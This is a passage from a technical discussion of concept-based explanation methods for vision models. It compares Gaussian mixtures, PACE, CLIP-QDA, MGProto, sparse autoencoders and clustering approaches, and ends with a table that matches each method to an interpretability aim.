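where the columns of $W_k$ are the cluster's main directions and $h$ gives the position along them. A patch could then belong to the striped cluster and have a coordinate for yellow. The cluster answers "what kind of patch is this?" and the coordinates answer "which variety?". A yellow direction in the striped cluster still has no built-in connection to the one in the spotted cluster, so the model learns the same property many times over.

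Fel, Kowal and Byun tested this type of mixture on artificial data with known curved concepts and found that adding block sparsity greatly improved it. But they built that data by summing several concepts, which a mixture assumes doesn't happen. The test shows how the method fails when this assumption is wrong, and the result could be different on patches that mostly show one thing.

### Gaussians in other places

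Other methods use Gaussians to model whole images instead of patches, which avoids much of the difficulty. CLIP-QDA, which Rocchi and colleagues list among the concept bottleneck models, starts with a list of phrases and uses CLIP to score how well each one fits an image. It then fits a Gaussian to each class's scores and assigns an image to the class whose Gaussian best matches its scores. Because each class has its own covariance, the boundaries between classes can be curved. An image can score highly for both "striped" and "yellow", so the combination doesn't need an extra cluster, and each axis is already named by its phrase.

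Prototypical concept-based explanations fit a mixture to relevance vectors, which give each concept's contribution to a prediction. Each cluster represents a typical way the model arrives at a class. For "albatross", one cluster might contain images where feathers contributed most, and another might contain images where the sea did. An image far from all clusters got its label for unusual reasons. PACE's $\theta_m$ measures only how much of each concept is present, so clustering it would group images by the concepts they contain rather than by why the model classified them as it did.

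MGProto builds Gaussians into the classifier. It represents each class by several prototypes, each with a mean and a spread, and computes the label from how well the image's parts fit them. This makes the explanation part of the computation, but the user has to train a new model.

These uses suggest combining the two methods, which PACE's design doesn't rule out. An additive dictionary could represent properties that occur together in a patch, and a Gaussian mixture could then model the concept amounts or contributions of whole images to find common patterns and outliers.

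### Matching the method to the aim

| Aim | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a dataset in about 100 visual patterns | Gaussian mixture or PACE, compared with k-means | Combinations of properties need their own clusters |
| Get a quick map of the regions in an image | K-means, as in NAVE | No measure of spread, and poor results on ViT-Base |
| Find patches unlike the training data | Gaussian mixture with thresholds from held-out images | Needs reliable covariances |
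| Separate properties that occur together | Archetypal sparse autoencoder | Thousands of concepts to inspect |
| Divide a linear classifier's score among concepts | Sparse autoencoder on the vectors that the classifier reads | The reconstruction error also contributes |
| Describe variation within a concept | Block-sparse featurizer or mixture of factor analysers | Little evidence yet on models trained to classify |
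| Explain one class in a convolutional network | CRAFT | Concepts aren't comparable between classes |
| Compare layers or models without assuming a shape | UMAP and HDBSCAN | Many patches end up as noise |
| Follow an image through the network | Cluster Paths, or transcoders for links between features | Cluster Paths shows which groups an image passes through, not what causes the output |
| Find typical and unusual reasons for a label | Gaussian mixture over relevance vectors | Depends on the method that assigns relevance |
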